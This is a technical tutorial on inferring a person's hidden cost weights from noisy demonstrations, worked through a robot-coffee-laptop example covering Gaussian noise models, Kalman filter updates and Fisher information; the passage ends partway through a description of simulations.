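# Inferring a person's hidden cost weights from noisy demonstrations

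## The problem of reading cost weights from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's goals from their behaviour. It takes examples of good, or fairly good, actions and computes an objective that would account for them, whereas ordinary planning software computes good actions from a stated objective. It is useful when people can do a task but cannot easily write down what doing it well means. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could both drive competently but did not believe they could specify how a good driver trades off following distance against speed, lane changes and distance from pedestrians.

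The problem also arises well outside robotics. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, and a health economist who wants to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit when they choose treatments. In each case the observer has a log of decisions, but the log doesn't record how much the decision-maker valued anything.

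### A cup of coffee and a laptop

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states that a robot passes through while doing a task. The *environment* is the part of the situation that the robot does not choose, such as where the furniture stands and where the robot starts. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a trajectory in its environment, for instance its length or its closeness to an obstacle, and φ(x) denotes the list of feature values for trajectory x. The *cost weights* θ are numbers saying how much the person minds each feature. The total cost of a trajectory is the weighted sum

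θ · φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …

and the person prefers trajectories with a lower total. Much of the literature speaks of rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

The linear form is a substantial assumption because it fixes in advance which features the person can care about and leaves only their weights to be inferred. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) explicitly assumes that the human and the robot both know the features but only the human knows the weights. In its example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee for its user. The arm can already avoid obstacles, but it has no information on whether this user minds coffee passing over a laptop.

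A stripped-down version of that scene is small enough to work through by hand. A robot carries coffee past a laptop and chooses one thing, the clearance d at which it passes, which can be any real number. The first feature is the detour, φ₁ = d². The second is closeness, φ₂ = (2 − d)², which shrinks as the clearance approaches 2. The weights are 1 − w on the detour and w on closeness, with w between 0 and 1, so the cost is

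C(d) = (1 − w)d² + w(2 − d)².

Making the weights add up to one costs nothing here, because doubling both of them would leave every comparison between clearances as it was. (The closeness feature grows again beyond d = 2, which is odd as a description of closeness. No w in the allowed range makes such a clearance the best one, so the oddity does no harm.)

The *forward problem* is to find the best trajectory given the weights. The slope of C is 2(1 − w)d − 2w(2 − d) = 2d − 4w, which equals zero at d = 2w. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum. Substituting d = 2w into the features gives 4w² for the detour and 4(1 − w)² for closeness. A person with w = 0.75 wants a clearance of 1.5, with feature values of 2.25 and 0.25. Someone who minds the two features equally, with w = 0.5, wants a clearance of 1, which gives both features a value of 1.

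The *inverse problem* is to infer the weights from the trajectory. If the person passes the laptop at exactly the best clearance, d, then w = d/2, so a clearance of 1.5 gives w = 0.75.

How much does a wrong answer matter? *Regret* measures this. It is the extra cost, under the person's true weights, of what the robot did compared with the best it could have done. Rearranging the cost gives

C(d) = (d − 2w)² + 4w(1 − w).

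No choice of clearance can reduce the second term, so the regret of passing at d is (d − 2w)². A robot that assumes w is 0.5 when it is actually 0.75 passes at a clearance of 1 instead of 1.5. Its regret is 0.25, on top of an unavoidable cost of 0.75.

### Why infer weights when the robot could copy

A robot that will only ever pass the same laptop on the same table doesn't need to estimate w to get to 1.5. It could repeat what the person did. This is *imitation learning*, which in its simplest form fits a mapping from situations to actions and makes no assumption about their purpose.

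Copying goes wrong when the environment changes. Suppose that on a second, cluttered table the same clearance requires twice the detour, so φ₁ = 2d². The best clearance is now 2w/(2 − w), which is 1.2 for w = 0.75. A robot that learned the weight finds this by solving the forward problem again, but one that learned the action still passes at 1.5, which gives a cost of 1.3125 when the minimum cost is 1.2. Abbeel and Ng made the same point about motorway driving, where blindly following an expert's trajectory would fail because the traffic is different each time. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they presented this as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning and did not try to prove it.

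Economists infer preferences to predict how people would behave under policies that have not been tried. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that past sales contain almost no direct evidence of what buyers would do under a lower one. Researchers instead used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model fitted to 110 million trips improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is good evidence that inferred preferences are useful at scale, but weaker evidence that they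 are the travellers' actual preferences, since a wrong set of weights can still rank routes well.

The argument for transfer also holds only if the person's weights stay the same from one environment to the next. If somebody keeps coffee far from this laptop because the laptop is new and borrowed, then the weight of 0.75 applies only to that laptop, and a robot that uses it at another desk may do no better than one that copies the demonstrations.

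### Where the question came from

According to *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020), the problem of inferring costs from behaviour dates back to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Kalman considered systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a standard setting in control engineering, and found a necessary and sufficient condition for a given linear control rule to be optimal. The problem later became known as *inverse optimal control*.

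Russell (1998) brought the question to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, asking which reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and its physical surroundings. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized the set of all reward functions that make a given *policy* optimal, where a policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. They found that this set is usually large, so even optimal behaviour does not fully determine the reward. They also derived three algorithms, two for the case where the observer knows the whole policy and one for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories.

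The distinction between inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning is not consistent across papers. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* uses the first term when the observer has the optimal policy itself, and the second when the observer has noisy demonstrations and no model of the system's motion. Losey and O'Malley treat the terms as synonyms, and Abbeel and Ng use the newer term, inverse reinforcement learning, while assuming a known model of motion.

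Operations researchers developed a parallel line of work called *inverse optimization*, which Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) survey in *Inverse Optimization*. In 1992, Burton and Toint estimated the costs of the links in a network from the shortest paths through it. In 2001, Ahuja and Orlin showed that when a problem has a linear objective and linear constraints, finding the objective from the solution can also be a linear problem, and so no harder in kind than the original. Most of this early work used a single observed solution. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) points out that it also assumed the solution was optimal, which guarantees that some set of weights will fit.

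### When two demonstrations disagree

People soon break that guarantee. Suppose the person carries the coffee past the laptop twice, with nothing in the room changed, at clearances of 1.4 and 1.6. The first is optimal only if w = 0.7 and the second only if w = 0.8, so the exact inverse problem has no solution, even though anyone watching would say that this person likes to pass at about 1.5. More demonstrations cannot resolve the conflict, because each one only adds a requirement. Even a single demonstration can leave the problem without a solution. For example, a clearance of 2.1 would need w = 1.05, which is outside the allowed range.

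Noisy demonstrations are normal. Losey and O'Malley note that guiding a robot arm with many joints is physically hard, and that people may not know exactly what they want. Chan and colleagues also point to noisy measurements and to circumstances the observer did not record.

Inverse optimization drops the requirement of a perfect fit and chooses the weights that minimize some measure of misfit, called a *loss*. One common loss is the amount by which the observed decisions fall short of optimal cost. For the two demonstrations, its average is ½[(1.4 − 2w)² + (1.6 − 2w)²], which is smallest at w = 0.75. Another is the distance between each observed decision and the optimal one. Its average here is 0.1 for every w from 0.7 to 0.8, so all the weights in that interval tie for the best fit. The two losses give different answers even on this very easy problem. Chan and colleagues report that the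 distance loss has better statistical properties, since under certain conditions its estimates approach the best fit the model allows as data accumulate, but that losses based on cost are often much easier to compute. Which loss suits a particular person depends on how that person's errors arise, which a loss function doesn't specify.

Abbeel and Ng's method, *feature matching*, avoids having to learn the person's weights. Because the cost is linear in the features, two policies with the same average feature values have the same average cost under any weights, including the person's unknown ones. If the feature averages differ, the average costs differ by at most the distance between the two lists of averages, provided the weight vector has length at most one. A robot that reproduces the demonstrator's average features therefore performs about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's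 own standard.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 1.

At the end, the robot can mix the collected policies, picking one at random before each run, to bring its average features within ε of the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a bounded number of rounds, and gave a generous upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee to hold with high probability. In their test problem, a grid world with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99 (each step counts for one per cent less than the one before), their formula requires about 100,000 demonstrations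 to come within a tenth of the largest possible reward with 95 per cent confidence.

In the laptop example, the clearances 1.4 and 1.6 have average feature values of 2.26 for the detour and 0.26 for closeness. No single clearance produces that pair, but a robot that chooses between 1.4 and 1.6 with equal probability matches it exactly, so its average cost equals the person's for every w. A robot that always passes at 1.5 scores 2.25 and 0.25, which is lower on both features, so it does better than the person whatever the person's weights are. Exact matching reproduces the person's unsteadiness as well as their preferences. It also gives no estimate of w to use at the cluttered table.

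Separating a person's cost weights from the noise in their demonstrations requires a *demonstrator model*, a rule that gives the probability of each demonstration for each possible set of weights. For a fixed demonstration, that probability as a function of the weights is the *likelihood*. The *prior* is the distribution of belief over weights before any demonstration, and the *posterior* is the distribution afterwards. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled so that the total probability is one.

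Suppose w is either 0.5 or 0.75, each with prior probability one half. Suppose also that the demonstrator model gives a clearance of about 1.4 a probability of 0.1 if w = 0.5 and 0.4 if w = 0.75. After one demonstration with that clearance, the posterior probability of w = 0.75 is 0.8, and after a second it is about 0.94. This method can handle the disagreement that made the exact method fail, because a weight only has to make the demonstrations reasonably probable. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir applied it to inverse reinforcement learning, combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions.

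The figures 0.1 and 0.4 were assumed, but in practice they have to come from the demonstrator model. Losey and O'Malley use a model in which the person intends the optimal trajectory, and the observed feature values are that trajectory's values plus Gaussian noise.

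## A demonstrator whose feature values are optimal plus Gaussian noise

Losey and O'Malley's model of the person fits in one equation. Write x*(θ, E) for the trajectory with the lowest cost in environment E under the weights θ, and y for the list of feature values that the robot observes in the demonstration. The *Gaussian feature model* is

y = φ(x*(θ, E)) + n,

where n is a list of errors, one for each feature, with a Gaussian distribution that has mean zero and covariance N.

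The equation assumes that the person is aiming for the optimal trajectory and that their errors average out, so their mean feature values are exactly the optimal ones. Losey and O'Malley wrote the model for corrections, in which a person watches the robot's trajectory and then changes it. That person might only want to make the trajectory a bit better. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that many choices of intended trajectory are possible, and choose the optimal one to be consistent with earlier work.

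At the laptop, a person with w = 0.75 has optimal feature values of 2.25 for the detour and 0.25 for closeness. Under the model, observations scatter around that point in every direction, so one might have a detour of 2.0 and a closeness of 0.3.

### From the likelihood to least squares

Let r = y − φ(x*(θ, E)) be the gap between the observed and the optimal features. With k features, the likelihood of θ is

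p(y | θ) = (2π)^(−k/2) |N|^(−1/2) exp(−½ rᵀN⁻¹r).

The quantity rᵀN⁻¹r is a squared distance that measures each gap relative to the typical size of its error. For two features with independent errors of standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it equals r₁²/σ₁² + r₂²/σ₂².

If N doesn't depend on θ, the weights affect the likelihood only through this distance, and the likelihood is highest where the distance is smallest. Likelihoods of independent demonstrations multiply, so their exponents add. The maximum-likelihood weights therefore minimize the sum of rᵀN⁻¹r over all demonstrations, which is a weighted least-squares fit of optimal features to observed features.

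Take the observation (2.0, 0.3). A detour of 2.0 on its own would imply w = 0.707, and a closeness of 0.3 would imply w = 0.726. No single w gives both. With equal error variances, the fit minimizes

(2.0 − 4w²)² + (0.3 − 4(1 − w)²)²,

which is smallest at about w = 0.710. The answer is nearer to the one from the detour because, in this range, the optimal detour changes more than twice as fast with w as the optimal closeness does.

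When a person gives several demonstrations in the same environment, and N is the same for all of them, only their average features affect the fit, because the scatter around that average adds the same term for every θ. The clearances of 1.4 and 1.6, which no single w could explain exactly, have average features of 2.26 and 0.26. With equal variances, the fit gives w = 0.751. Abbeel and Ng's robot would reproduce those averages, whereas this fit looks for the weights that would make them nearly optimal. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) uses the same property for repeated observations of one decision. It replaces the observations with their average, so the size of the problem doesn't grow with the amount of data.

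The likelihood also helps in choosing between the two common loss functions. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026) associate the distance between observed and optimal decisions with random errors in the decision, and the shortfall in cost with random errors in the objective. Squared distance is therefore a sensible loss if one believes that the person's decisions deviate from the optimum by Gaussian errors.

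Least squares compares the observation with a computed optimum. A simpler method is to put the noisy demonstration into the equations that an optimal trajectory satisfies and solve for the weights. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (2023) explains that this estimate need not converge to the true weights, because the demonstration's errors enter the regression's explanatory variables, which ordinary regression assumes are free of error.

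### What the covariance says about the person

The diagonal entries of N are the error variances of the individual features. Suppose a person controls closeness more tightly than path length, with uncorrelated errors whose standard deviations are 0.3 for the detour and 0.1 for closeness. The fit to (2.0, 0.3) then moves from 0.710 to 0.718, towards the value that closeness alone implies. Multiplying all of N by four would not change this estimate, but it would make every other w less implausible, so the overall size of N determines how much the robot should update its beliefs about w after one demonstration.

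A diagonal N also implies that errors in different features are independent, which is implausible when a person is moving a robot arm. In Losey and O'Malley's coffee example, a user who pushes the arm away from the laptop also pushes it away from a nearby table, and a robot that treats both changes as intended learns to avoid a table that the user may want it to cross. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) reports that corrections to arms with many joints do not isolate what the person is trying to change. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) notes that users tend to correct more than one feature by accident, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) treats this as a persistent source of ambiguity in corrections.

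In the laptop example the correlation is easy to work out. Someone who intends a clearance of 1.5 and passes slightly too far out, by δ, raises the detour by about 3δ and lowers closeness by about δ. The two errors have opposite signs. Keep the standard deviations at 0.3 and 0.1, but let the correlation be −0.8:

N = [0.09, −0.024; −0.024, 0.01].

A person with w = 0.75 might produce either (2.0, 0.3) or (2.0, 0.2). In the first, the detour is too short and the closeness too high, as happens when the robot passes too near the laptop. In the second, both are too low. Under the diagonal N the two observations are equally probable, each with a squared distance of 0.94. Under the correlated N the squared distances are 0.77 and 4.48, which makes (2.0, 0.3) about six times as probable as (2.0, 0.2). The correlation hardly changes the estimate from (2.0, 0.3), which becomes w = 0.723. It matters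 more for deciding which observations should count as surprising.

Losey and colleagues handled accidental changes differently, by letting the robot learn only about the one feature that best matches each correction. This requires no estimate of N, but it discards information whenever a person means to change two features at once.

The noise covariance N has three distinct entries for two features and 55 for ten. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi point out that the covariance is generally unknown in practice, and they estimate it jointly with the weights. Repeated demonstrations in one environment help, because their spread around their own average can be used to estimate N even when the weights are unknown, although it can't be used to detect an error that is the same every time.

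### Three sources of error

*Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* lists three reasons why data about decisions are noisy: the recording process introduces measurement error, the decision-maker deviates from the optimum, or the form of the model does not match how the person really decides. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, repeat the list and cover all three cases with the single assumption that the noise has mean zero and is independent of the situation. This assumption fits some of the cases much better than others.

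The noise can come from measurement error. Suppose the person passes the laptop at exactly 1.5, while one instrument measures the detour and another the closeness. A reading of (2.0, 0.3) would not be surprising. N describes the instruments' errors, and an engineer can estimate it by measuring a known path many times. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) assumes this kind of noise, with zero-mean Gaussian errors in the measured states and control inputs. The errors may be correlated within a time step but are independent between time steps.

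Those errors are in the states, though, not the features. If a single sensor measures the clearance with an error e, and software computes both features from the reading, the detour comes out as (1.5 + e)² = 2.25 + 3e + e². The 3e averages to zero, but the e² averages to the variance of e. Closeness gains the same e², so both features are too high on average by that variance. Even for pure sensor error, the Gaussian feature model is exactly right only when the errors are added directly to the features.

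Losey and O'Malley attribute their noise to deviation by the person. For people who are unsure what they want, they add a second Gaussian term that lets the weights drift between corrections. If the person's hand slips by δ, the algebra is the same as for the faulty sensor. The clearances 1.4 and 1.6 average to the intended 1.5, but their average features are each 0.01 above the optimal values, which is why the fit above gave 0.751 and not 0.75. An observation of (2.0, 0.3) is impossible here, because a detour of 2.0 requires a clearance of about 1.414, where closeness is 0.343.

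Menner and Zeilinger (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Methods for Inverse Learning of Optimal Controllers*, instead add the Gaussian noise to the person's optimal control inputs. This represents someone who may not execute the intended plan optimally. The noisy inputs still move the system along a path it can physically follow, and the features are computed from that path.

*Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes an imperfect person without using probabilities. A person with *bounded rationality* accepts any possible decision whose cost is within some tolerance of the minimum. The observer can then look for the weights that explain all the data with the smallest tolerance. For clearances of 1.4 and 1.6, the result is w = 0.75 with a tolerance of 0.01. Errors in this model can only raise the cost,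 since no decision can do better than the minimum.

Errors can also come from a preference that the model leaves out. Suppose the person dislikes carrying coffee near the edge of the table, which neither feature measures, and so passes at 1.3 every time. The errors are then −0.56 in the detour and +0.24 in closeness in every demonstration, so they do not average to zero however many demonstrations there are. Because w = 0.65 fits the data perfectly, nothing observed at this table would reveal that the model is missing something. Zero-mean noise could describe these errors only if the missing preference changed the feature values in different directions in different environments and the changes cancelled out, and there is no general reason to expect that.

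An observer with scattered data may be unable to tell a person's deviations from measurement error. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues argue that the distinction still matters, because an observer who wants to predict behaviour should filter out measurement error but predict the person's suboptimal choices as they are. The distinction matters less for a robot that carries the coffee itself, since the person presumably doesn't want it to imitate their slips, but it matters a lot for a robot that shares the table and has to avoid the person's arm.

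### Observations that cost less than the optimum

There is a conceptual objection to the model, which applies however small the noise is:

1. The optimal trajectory costs no more than any other trajectory that is possible in the environment.
2. Under the model, the cost of an observation at the true weights is θ · φ(x*) + θ · n. The second term is a weighted sum of zero-mean Gaussian errors, so it is also Gaussian, with mean zero and variance θᵀNθ.
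3. Unless that variance is zero, θ · n is negative half the time, and half the observations cost less than the optimum.
4. If an observation lists the features of a trajectory that the person really performed, its cost cannot be below the minimum.

At least half of the observations the model predicts therefore cannot be real trajectories. One example is (2.0, 0.3). At w = 0.75 its cost is 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.725, which is below the minimum of 0.75. Its cost is below the minimum for every w between 0.625 and 0.8, a range that includes the least-squares estimates above. No clearance produces this pair of features, whatever the weights.

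In this example, the problem affects more than half of the observations. The robot chooses only one number, so the features of all possible clearances lie on a single curve, and a Gaussian spread over the whole plane has no chance of landing exactly on it. For instance, (2.5, 0.3) has a cost of 0.85, well above the minimum, but is still impossible. A real arm has many more ways to move than it has features, so many of the observations above the minimum cost could correspond to real trajectories, but those below it still couldn't. Gaussian errors can also put features outside their limits. Losey and O'Malley scale their features to lie between 0 and 1. Closeness in the laptop example is a square, so it can't be negative, yet with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1 the model makes it negative about 0.6 per cent of the time.

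Ahmadi and colleagues argue that zero-mean noise of any shape must put some observations outside the possible set. They consider a linear problem with a unique optimum, in which each feature is one coordinate of the decision. If every observation were a possible decision, none could cost less than the optimum, so the errors in cost would never be negative. Since those errors average to zero, they would all have to be zero. Every observation would then be the unique optimum, and there would be no noise. They also note that if the recorded decisions are always possible ones, their average converges to something other than the optimal decision, and the estimate need not converge to that decision either.

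The argument also applies to features because cost is linear in them, but it now excludes only zero-mean noise that changes the cost.

The reply depends on where the noise comes from. If it is measurement error, premise 4 is false and the objection does not apply to the Gaussian feature model. The measured values are near the features of a real trajectory, but they need not be the features of any trajectory themselves. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* models each observation as an optimal decision plus independent measurement noise, and Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi note that observations with Gaussian errors may fall outside the feasible set.

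If the noise is the person's own deviation, premise 4 is true and the model cannot be exactly correct, but it can still be a good approximation when the deviations are small. A slip of 0.1 from a clearance of 1.5 changes the features by 0.31 and −0.09. The straight-line approximation for a slip of δ, which is 3δ and −δ, gives 0.3 and −0.1. These approximate errors average to zero and leave the cost unchanged, since 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0. At an optimum, small changes in the trajectory have almost no effect on the cost, so small human errors fall mainly in the directions that the argument about zero-mean noise does not rule out. The approximation is poor for a slip of 0.5, where it gives changes of 1.5 and −0.5 but the true changes are 1.75 and −0.25.

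This suggests a better N for human error. Slips with a standard deviation of 0.1 still give the features standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1, but now with a correlation of −1. The variance θᵀNθ is then zero and premise 3 no longer applies, whereas with the diagonal N the observed cost has a standard deviation of about 0.11 around a minimum of 0.75. But the right matrix depends on the weights the robot is trying to learn. For someone with w = 0.5, who aims for a clearance of 1, the same slips would give both features a standard deviation of 0.2. N can be allowed to vary with θ in this way, but the fit is then no longer ordinary weighted least squares, and the model loses much of its convenience.

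Other models allow only possible observations from the start. One adds noise to the weights, and the person optimizes perfectly for the resulting weights. Li and colleagues mention this as an alternative and test their method under it, and Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi develop it in full. At the laptop, changing w from 0.7 to 0.8 changes the clearance from 1.4 to 1.6. But this person only does things that are optimal under some weights, and so could never pass at 2.1. The Boltzmann model assigns probabilities directly to possible trajectories, with low probabilities for those with high costs.

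Losey and O'Malley tested how their estimator, a Kalman filter, copes with a person who violates the Gaussian assumption. Their simulated user corrected only the point on the robot's path furthest from the intended path, moving it towards its intended position. The robot had to learn two weights, for the laptop and the table, across 48 possible environments. It still learned faster, and with less regret, than a robot using an earlier method that keeps only a single best estimate. This is some evidence that the approximation is usable. But the earlier method has no noise covariance, and the test didn't include a model that allows only possible trajectories, so we don't know how much accuracy the filter loses by allowing impossible observations.

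## Computing the estimate and its uncertainty

A least-squares fit gives one value for w but doesn't show how far off it might be, while the posterior gives both. A computer can evaluate the posterior at a hundred values of a single weight, but with ten weights the same grid has 10²⁰ points, each of which requires solving the forward problem. Losey and O'Malley instead use a *Kalman filter*, which summarises the robot's belief as a mean and a covariance and updates both after each demonstration.

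An ordinary Kalman filter is exact when the observations are linear functions of the unknown quantity plus Gaussian noise. Optimal features are usually not linear in the weights; at the laptop, for example, they are 4w² and 4(1 − w)². The *extended* Kalman filter replaces these curves with their tangents at the current estimate, then proceeds as if the problem were linear.

### One update, step by step

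Let θ̂ be the mean of the robot's belief and P its covariance. When a demonstration with features y arrives, the robot does the following:

1. Add M, the covariance of any drift in the person's weights since the last demonstration, to P.
2. Solve the forward problem for θ̂, which gives the predicted features φ(x*(θ̂, E)).
3. Compute the *Jacobian* H, a matrix of the rates at which the optimal features change as each weight changes.
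4. Compute the *gain*, K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + N)⁻¹.
5. Move the mean to θ̂ + K[y − φ(x*(θ̂, E))].
6. Shrink the covariance to (I − KH)P, where I is the identity matrix.

The gain determines how far the estimate moves for a given difference between the observed and predicted features. It is large when the current estimate of the weights is uncertain and small when the demonstrations are noisy.

Suppose that before any demonstration the robot's belief about w has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so P = 0.04. The errors in the two features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, so each diagonal entry of N is 0.25. There is no drift. The robot then observes (2.0, 0.3).

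At w = 0.5 the best clearance is 1 and the predicted features are (1, 1), so the surprise is (1.0, −0.7).

H has two factors: how the features change with the trajectory, and how the optimal trajectory changes with the weights. Computing the second factor doesn't require solving the forward problem again. The slope of the cost, 2d − 4w, has to stay at zero as w changes, so d must rise twice as fast as w. At a clearance of 1, the detour changes by 2 per unit of clearance and closeness by −2. Multiplying each by the second factor, 2, gives H = (4, −4). *Gradient based Bilevel for Inverse Optimal Control, a Riemannian approach* (Dahmani, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding formula for whole trajectories with constraints, where a matrix of second derivatives replaces the coefficient 2 in the slope.

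The gain is (0.1046, −0.1046). The new mean is 0.5 + 0.1046 × (1.0 + 0.7) = 0.678. KH is 0.837, so the variance falls from 0.04 to 0.0065 and the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.081.

The exact posterior peaks at 0.679, so using the tangents barely changes the estimate here. This is partly luck, because both tangents underestimate their features by the same amount, 4e², when w differs from 0.5 by e. The gain depends on the difference between the features, so these errors cancel.

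*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the extended Kalman filter as a form of Newton's method, a standard way of minimizing a function using its slope and curvature. In this view, P is the inverse of the curvature of the misfit, and the filter takes one Newton step for each observation. The robot can take a second step by recomputing H at 0.678 and repeating the update from the original prior, which gives 0.679 with a standard deviation of 0.077.

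The update for a second demonstration starts from the results of the first. If the second demonstration has features (2.5, 0.2), the mean moves to 0.734 and the standard deviation falls to 0.058. If instead the person's weight drifts between demonstrations with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same observation moves the mean further, to 0.743, because the old estimate is less certain. Drift also limits how precise the estimate can become. For a person whose w stays near 0.75, the standard deviation settles at about 0.054 no matter how many demonstrations the robot sees.

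The observation y appears in step 5 but not in step 6, so for a given H the covariance shrinks by the same amount whatever the person does. Suppose the robot's first observation had been (5, 5), which is far from the features of any clearance. The surprise would be (4, 4), its two components would cancel, and the mean would stay at 0.5. The standard deviation would still fall to 0.081. A robot that relies on P alone would become more confident after a demonstration that should have made it doubt its model. It can guard against this by checking whether each surprise is plausible given HPHᵀ + N, but the filter doesn't include this check.

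### The perceptron update

Losey and O'Malley present their filter as an extension of the *Preference Perceptron*, which earlier work had used to teach robot arms from corrections. The perceptron assumes only that a correction is better than the robot's original trajectory, by the person's own standard. After each correction, it lowers the cost weight of any feature that the person increased and raises the cost weight of any feature that the person decreased. At the laptop this becomes

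new w = old w + α × (change in detour − change in closeness),

where α is a *learning rate* that the designer chooses.

If the robot planned to pass at a clearance of 1 and the corrected trajectory has features (2.0, 0.3), w rises by 1.7α. A learning rate α of 0.1046 gives w = 0.678, the same as the filter. But a rate of 0.01 gives 0.517 and a rate of 0.2 gives 0.84, and the perceptron update includes no rule for choosing the rate.

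The filter computes its gain from P, H and N. At the second demonstration above, the gain is 0.073 for the detour and −0.035 for closeness. Both gains have shrunk because the robot is now more certain of w. The gain for closeness has shrunk more because, at the new estimate, closeness responds less to w than the detour does.

The filter's advantage depends on its stronger assumption about the person, that each correction aims at the optimum. Suppose someone with w = 0.75 always moves the path only 40 per cent of the way from the robot's choice to their own. They move the first path from 1 to 1.2. The filter treats 1.2 as a noisy attempt at the best clearance, and its estimate rises to 0.584. After three such corrections the estimate is 0.632 with a standard deviation of 0.049, so the true value is 2.4 standard deviations away. A perceptron with its rate fixed at 0.1046 gets closer to the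 true value, reaching 0.676, because its rate doesn't shrink, but it gives no measure of its uncertainty. Including some drift in the filter would also keep its gain from shrinking so fast.

### Fisher information

*Fisher information* measures how much a demonstration can reveal about the weights. It is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at the true weights, which describes how sharply the probability of the data falls as one moves away from them.

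In the Gaussian feature model it has a simple form when N is known and fixed. Changing w by a small amount ε changes the predicted features by Hε, which lowers the expected log-likelihood by ½ε²HᵀN⁻¹H. The Fisher information is therefore

HᵀN⁻¹H.

At the laptop this equals 256[w² + (1 − w)²], which is 128 at w = 0.5 and 160 at w = 0.75. Of the 160, the detour contributes 144 and closeness 16. If the robot could measure only one of the two features for a person with w = 0.75, it should measure the detour.

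The filter's covariance update is the same calculation in another form. The *precision* of a belief is the inverse of its variance. Each demonstration adds its Fisher information, evaluated at the current estimate, to the precision of the robot's belief. The prior precision is 1/0.04 = 25, and adding 128 gives 153, which corresponds to the standard deviation of 0.081 found above.

Information from independent samples of the same kind adds up (*Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, 2018), so ten demonstrations by a person with w = 0.75 carry a total Fisher information of 1,600. Under the *Cramér-Rao bound*, the covariance of an unbiased estimator cannot be smaller than the inverse of the Fisher information (*Fisher Information Field*, 2020). An unbiased estimate of w therefore cannot have a standard deviation below 0.079 with one demonstration, or below 0.025 with ten.

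The bound describes the best case, and *Trajectory Synthesis for Fisher Information Maximization* (2017) points out that it does not limit how large the covariance may be in a given trial. It also applies only to unbiased estimators. *Fisher Information Field* notes that nonlinear maximum-likelihood estimates are generally biased, though the bias tends to fall as the information rises. Finally, the calculation assumes that N is correct. If the person's errors are twice as large as the robot assumes, the true information is a quarter of what the robot computes.

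With several weights, the Fisher information is a matrix that may be large in some directions and close to zero in others. For a class of control problems, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints*, build a matrix from the sensitivities of the optimal behaviour to the weights. This matrix matches HᵀN⁻¹H when the noise is equal and independent in everything observed. They prove that if it is positive definite, meaning that every small change in the weights has a first-order effect on the observed behaviour, then no other nearby weights produce the same behaviour. They also show that, under a closely related condition, the error in the estimated weights is at most proportional to the noise.

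Yu and Wang also warn that optimal behaviour may not be a differentiable function of the weights, because a constraint can start or stop binding. This can stall the extended filter. Suppose a shelf limits the robot's clearance from the laptop to 1.2. Everyone with w above 0.6 then passes at exactly 1.2. If the robot's estimate is 0.65, small changes in w do not change the best clearance, so H and the gain are both zero. The estimate would then never move, even if the person repeatedly demonstrated a clearance of 0.8, which is strong evidence for a w of about 0.4.

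An *unscented* Kalman filter is less vulnerable to this. It solves the forward problem at several weights spread around the current mean and uses the results in place of a derivative, so it can detect a response as long as one of those weights is below 0.6. Losey and O'Malley explain their method with the extended filter because it is simpler, but use the unscented filter in their simulations. They also use the predicted covariance to choose environments where corrections will be informative, and to plan cautiously once the corrections stop.

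### Losey and O'Malley's simulations

In the simulations mentioned earlier, where the user corrects only the worst point on the robot's path, three robots learn weights for the laptop and the table. One uses the perceptron and another uses the filter, both in random environments. The third uses an active version of the filter, which picks whichever of the 48 environments is expected to shrink its covariance most. Expressed as rewards, the true weights are +1 and −1.

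Losey and O'Malley ran the perceptron and the filter 100 times each. They ran the active filter once, because it chooses environments deterministically and so has no random variation to average out.

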